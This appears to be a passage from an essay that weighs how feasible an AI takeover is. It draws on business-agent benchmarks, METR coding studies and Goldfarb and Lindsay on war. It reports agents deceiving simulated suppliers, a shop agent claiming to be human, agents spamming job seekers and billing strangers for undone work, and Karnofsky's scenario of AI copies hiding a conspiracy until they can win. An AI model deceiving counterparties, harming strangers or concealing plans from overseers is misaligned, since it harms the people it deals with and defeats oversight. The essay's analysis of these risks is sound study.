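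Large numbers of copies would also make a conspiracy harder to hide. If each of 1,000 copies had a 0.1% chance per year of doing something that exposed the plan, the chance of exposure within a year would be 63%. Karnofsky expects most of the copies to behave well until they have a real chance of winning, like a population before a revolution. He also expects scattered incidents that don't make people stop using AI. The containment failures that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 fit this prediction, although they show no sign of a coordinated plan.

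### Agents in charge of a business

Running a business is a small test of long plans, because customers, suppliers and rivals all respond to what the owner does. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as possible from a vending machine in San Francisco. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email and set prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, some deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

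OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the 2026 ranking with an average of $15,515. The best models worked steadily through the whole year and either bargained persistently or found cheaper suppliers. So current models can stay coherent over thousands of steps, at least in a simulator. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, four times Astra's average. The best score has been rising by about $822 a month, and at that rate would reach the estimate in almost five years.

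Andon Labs also runs a version in which models compete at the same location. The results below are from its 2026 post *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*.

| Model | Average when alone | Average against the other two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three models earned less with rivals nearby, as most shopkeepers would. They didn't collude, which is slightly reassuring about Karnofsky's scenario, though four vending-machine games are a very small test. All three deceived their simulated suppliers in familiar ways. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments.

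Real people were harder to deal with. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic reports that mischievous employees persuaded it to sell them products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. The second phase used better models and tools, and the shop became profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. People could still manipulate it, and it still ran into legal problems.

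The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026, removed the human helpers. Three leading models each thought up and ran five real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business got $1,000, a bank account, web hosting and email, and ran for 77 hours. The agents weren't allowed to contact strangers to sell to them.

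| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, and none of the models found a quick and surprising way to make any. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least, and an agent that did nothing would have beaten it. The test doesn't show that the models were worse than people, because it had no human competitors and few human founders make a profit in their first three days either.

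Bottleneck Labs set fewer rules. It gave each of its seven agents $300 and an unlocked computer and told them to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers and sent them so much spam that one recipient complained in public. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that the service providers blocked it, so it switched to billing strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Qwen revised its plan when people responded, as the critics of Barak and Edelman would expect, but the new plan was worse. Most of the agents were asleep most of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

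Software has the same gap between automatic scores and useful work. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but METR judged that none of the passing solutions it reviewed could be used without changes. In a larger METR comparison from 2026, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. These models are older than the ones in the business tests, so the gap may have narrowed.

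Narayanan's team at Princeton has measured agents' reliability, which is closer to what a long plan needs than accuracy is. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time. Its owner can depend on it for particular tasks only in the first case. The team combined consistency with three other measures, including whether the agent can tell that it has failed. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points, according to AI as Normal Technology. An agent that doesn't notice its own failures can't revise its plan, so for now the less favourable figures for 50-step plans are probably more realistic.

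These results slightly lower two of the estimates in the negotiation example. Suppose that business results this poor were 75% likely if machines can find better negotiating strategies and 85% likely if they can't. Then the probability that machines can find them falls from about 76% to 74%. The contrast between simulated profits and real losses is also weak evidence against the claim that such strategies would work when carried out. If that contrast was 80% likely when the claim is true and 90% likely when it is false, the claim's probability falls from about 60% to 57%. The probability that negotiators have missed better strategies stays at about 88%, since agents that struggle to sell anything provide little evidence about what skilled people have overlooked.

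### What war would add

If people fought back against a takeover, the AI systems would also have to win a war. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay explain why war is hard for AI. They argue that machine learning makes predictions easy to produce, but that predictions are valuable only with good data and clear judgement about what the user wants. Military logistics often has both, since an army has long records of truck breakdowns and knows it wants the trucks to run.

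Commanders in battle often lack both reliable data and clear goals. Wars are rare and differ from one another, and an enemy has good reason to hide, change its methods and supply false information. Leaders also disagree about what they are fighting for and what sacrifices are worth making, and their aims may change during the war. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make human judgement more important in war, and they expect each side to attack the other's data.

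An AI system trying to seize power might avoid the second problem, because it could have one clear goal and no allies or voters to satisfy. That would give it an advantage over a divided alliance. It would still be short of data, with no earlier takeovers to learn from and no way to rehearse against the real governments and armies it had to defeat. The defenders would have no earlier attempts to study either, so they might not recognise the first steps of a takeover.
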